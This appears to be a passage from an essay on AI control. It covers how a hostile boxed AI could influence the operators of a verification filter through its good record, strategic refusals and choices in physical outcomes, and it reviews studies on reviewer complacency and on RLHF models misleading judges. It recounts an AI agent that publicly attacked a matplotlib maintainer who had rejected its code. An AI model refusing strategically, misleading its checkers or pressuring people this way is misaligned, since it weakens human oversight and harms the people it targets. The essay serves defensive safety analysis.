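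Participants in the experiments also mostly trusted the AI from the start, rather than coming to trust it slowly, and their trust fell only when they saw it make mistakes. A verified filter withholds outputs that fail the check, so operators may never see the mistakes that would have made them more careful.

A record of a thousand good controllers is mainly evidence that the filter works, and the operators would be wrong to treat it as evidence that the AI is safe without the filter. Suppose they think there is a one-in-ten chance that the AI is hostile, and that a hostile AI would behave well for as long as the filter was running. A hostile AI and a harmless one would then produce the same thousand good controllers, so after seeing them the operators should still put the chance at one in ten.

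People do give AI more freedom as they get used to it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes Anthropic's study of its programming agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users gave it more autonomy. Trust may be one reason, but the product was also improving, and experienced users were setting it more ambitious tasks.

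### Refusals where the rules are strictest

An AI can also influence operators by declining to answer. Suppose a company has forty reactors like the one in the earlier example, half with a limit of five degrees and half with a limit of two. The AI supplies a controller for every reactor with the five-degree limit and declines the requests for the others. The company might conclude that no controller can meet the two-degree limit and raise it to five.

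In fact, k = 1.1 would easily meet the stricter limit, and one line of algebra confirms it. For a power grid, there might be no such simple check. The operators would have only the pattern of refusals to go on, and that pattern looks like an engineering result even though each refusal conveys a single bit.

An honest AI could produce a similar pattern, because strict rules are harder to meet. The rule may even be the problem. If the world model allows disturbances larger than the temperature limit, no controller can pass, and the engineers ought to change something. So never loosening a rule after a refusal would sometimes be a mistake.

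Where feasible, the operators could demand an interactive proof that no solution exists. They could also include some strict tasks that human engineers have already solved, and stop treating refusals as evidence that no solution exists if the AI declines one of those. This may not work if the AI can recognize the tests. More simply, the operators could decide beforehand what happens after a refusal, such as passing the task to human engineers, so that loosening the rule isn't the easiest way to get an answer.

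### Outputs that change people's surroundings

A controller that meets its specification still changes the conditions people live in, and they react to those conditions. Ammann's 2026 thesis lists transport signalling, power dispatch and healthcare triage among the possible uses of verified systems, and all three affect people who have never heard of the filter.

Suppose a grid's specification allows each district up to ten hours without power a year. An AI controller that spreads the cuts over summer nights meets the specification, and so does one that puts all ten hours into a single freezing weekend. After the freezing weekend, residents might well demand that the company give the AI control of more power stations, or relax the limits on those it already controls. The AI would have influenced a political decision without communicating with anybody.

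Specification writers can rule out some of this. The thesis suggests limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to its probability if nobody had acted. That would exclude a controller that made dangerous power cuts more likely, but the AI could still choose who bears the smaller inconveniences. Requiring the single best controller by some stated measure would remove this choice too, if the AI can prove there is only one.

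Dependence is a more ordinary kind of physical influence. If a verified controller runs the grid well for ten years, the company may no longer employ anyone who can run it by hand. The operators would still have the authority to switch the AI off, but doing so would cause blackouts. Ammann's thesis treats a related danger as an open problem: if institutions adopt such systems, people might lose the means they now have to keep those institutions working in their interests.

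### How well people check AI's work

If the filter releases code, somebody may read it before it runs. That person could catch harmful code that the specification allowed, but experiments on reviewers give limited reason to rely on this.

Some early results suggested that AI makes people overconfident. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2023 experiment by Perry and colleagues in which 47 participants did security-related programming. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure.

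*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people are likely to approve. Human judges had three minutes to assess an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to assess a program. The training barely improved accuracy, but it made wrong answers more convincing. In one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. For programs, it rose by 18.3 percentage points. The trained model's programs were harder to read and often passed the simple tests that judges wrote.

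Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training software in Wen and colleagues' study had cut the texts so short that the model usually couldn't have known the right answer. The program that scored its answers didn't see the text. After Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults in one of the three set-ups and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer learned to exploit the scoring program. They didn't repeat the tests with human judges. It's therefore doubtful that ordinary training would have the effect Wen and colleagues reported, but the judges in the original study did accept many wrong answers. A hostile AI would have a reason to write convincing wrong answers even without faulty training software.

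More recent results suggest that habit is at least as much of a problem as deception. Claude Code can ask its user to approve each command before running it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid testers in which, at some point in the session, the text of one request changed to a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. But real users approve 97% of permission requests, and Anthropic thinks many do so by reflex.

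*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports an experiment with 385 participants in which reviewers accepted incorrect changes more often when the code was more complex. Telling them whether a human or an AI had written the change had no clear effect. The complexity result is a problem for a filter that strips out comments and variable names, because removing them can make code harder to understand.

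In Rahman and colleagues' survey of 239 practitioners, 64.9% said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human ones. If doubts remained at the end of a review, 43.9% said they would block an AI's change, compared with 19.4% for a human's. These answers describe what people think they do, and reviewers can only be wary of changes they look at.

Often nobody reviews the code an AI writes. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 changes that AI agents had proposed to popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. About 61% received no review, and a person took part in reviewing only about 16%. Within projects that received both AI and human changes, people helped to review about 30% of the AI's changes and 31% of the human ones, so the lack of review doesn't mean that people neglect AI-written code in particular. But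 when people did review an AI's change, another AI was usually reviewing it too, and some of the people's comments were only instructions to an agent.

Meanwhile, people have more AI-written code to review. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real programming sessions, found that in 41% of them, agents wrote more than 99% of the code that users kept. Code produced this way had security flaws at about 3.8 times the rate of code written by people alone.

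A verified filter would do much of this checking better than a tired reviewer, because it applies the same standard to the thousandth output as to the first. The reviewer would need to look only for harms that the specification missed, but those harms are probably harder to spot than the plainly dangerous commands that most of Anthropic's testers approved.

### An AI agent's attack on a reviewer

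In February 2026, an AI agent put public pressure on a person who had rejected its work. An account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts (pull request 31132, according to Willison 2026). Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed it. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code contributions, and that the maintainers had set this task aside for beginners to learn from.

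The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, then published a blog post attacking Shambaugh by name. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the agent's complaint that he had closed the request "Not because it was wrong" but because he didn't welcome AI contributors. The agent also accused him of "gatekeeping" in the post.

About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked to the agent's post instead of his account or the original discussion. The pressure didn't get the code accepted. The maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile and machine-specific to be worth having.

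The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and, in the account Shambaugh published, denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went out. The operator had given the agent very little guidance, with instructions such as "respond how you want", and kept it running for six days after the attack. A file describing the agent's personality included an instruction not to stand down when it was right. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted on its own, a 20% chance that its operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had been posing as an AI.

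The agent wasn't in a box, and a filter that released only checked code would have stopped the post. But the case suggests that an AI doesn't have to persuade the decision-maker if it can win over people around them. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes a similar case, in which an agent wrote several blog posts complaining about the Wikipedia editors who had banned it from contributing. Unboxed agents could put the same kind of pressure on the people who run a filter.

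### Keeping the AI away from the people who set the rules

An organisation can make sure that no single operator's mistake is enough to release something harmful. The most useful step is to separate duties. If the engineer who reads the AI's code can't change the specification, an AI that wins over the engineer must still pass the same filter. The engineer could be allowed to send only a short statement to the people who control the specification, who would never see the AI's output.

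Other industries already have rules of this kind. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes software work under the nuclear quality standard NQA-1, which requires someone other than the originator to verify it. When an AI agent writes the code, the person directing it counts as the originator and so can't also be the independent verifier.

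Requiring several approvers, as in Yudkowsky's committee variants, helps less if none of them is paying attention. If five people each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, the rate for Anthropic's testers, and did so independently, all five would approve about 48% of them. Asking people less often may work better. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, but only 3% of its requests to run single commands. Plans may give people more to disagree with, but the gap is also consistent with people thinking harder about a few large decisions than about hundreds of small ones. Changes to the specification should therefore be rare, and people should consider them separately from everyday approvals.

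The people who can change the rules should also have no contact with the AI, including through summaries it writes for them. This blocks persuasion by words, but they will still hear that production is up. To limit influence by results, the organisation could write down in advance what evidence would justify a looser rule, and exclude the AI's good record and its refusals. New measurements of the disturbances in a reactor would count, for example.

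Finally, the organisation should log every change, with the name of the person who approved it and the reasons in that person's own words. The nuclear software team kept logs of its AI sessions and found that AI-written summaries shortened or obscured what the agent had decided. A log can't prevent a bad change, but if each change takes effect only after a delay, other people have time to read the entry and object.

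These safeguards have drawbacks. Separating duties can prevent the engineer who knows the reactor best from working on its specification, and delays are harmful when a rule really is wrong, so managers will be tempted to make exceptions.

### Pressure that needs no persuasion

A company might remove its filter because a competitor without one is making more money, and a government might do so because it fears falling behind a rival. In either case the AI wouldn't have to persuade anybody. If filters are more likely to fail this way than through persuasion, keeping the AI's words away from people protects against the smaller danger.

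Many Claude Code users have already loosened their own checks. By June 2026, about half of its active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. There is no sign that Claude argued for this. The approval requests interrupted people's work, and people found ways to stop them. Gusto, an Anthropic customer, adopted the automatic check because constant requests were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

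A verified filter might hold up better under this kind of pressure than a human gatekeeper, since it doesn't interrupt anyone when an output passes. But it would be much more irritating when it refused a useful program for lack of a proof. Anthropic reports that teams using the automatic check complete about 25% more code changes, so in that case the safer option was also the more productive one. A strict filter would usually reduce productivity, and its owner would bear the loss.

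This kind of pressure threatens any safeguard that its owner can remove. Managers who could switch off a filter could also order a human gatekeeper to open the box, so the pressure is no reason to prefer a human gatekeeper to a filter.

Commercial pressure is also hard to separate from influence by results. The more valuable a boxed AI's outputs are, the more its owners will want what the filter blocks, and a hostile AI could strengthen that desire just by doing good work. Laws, or tamper-resistant hardware of the kind Tegmark and Omohundro propose, could take the decision about releasing blocked outputs away from the company. But the officials who wrote those laws or held the keys to the hardware would then become operators themselves, and would worry about voters and foreign rivals instead of customers.
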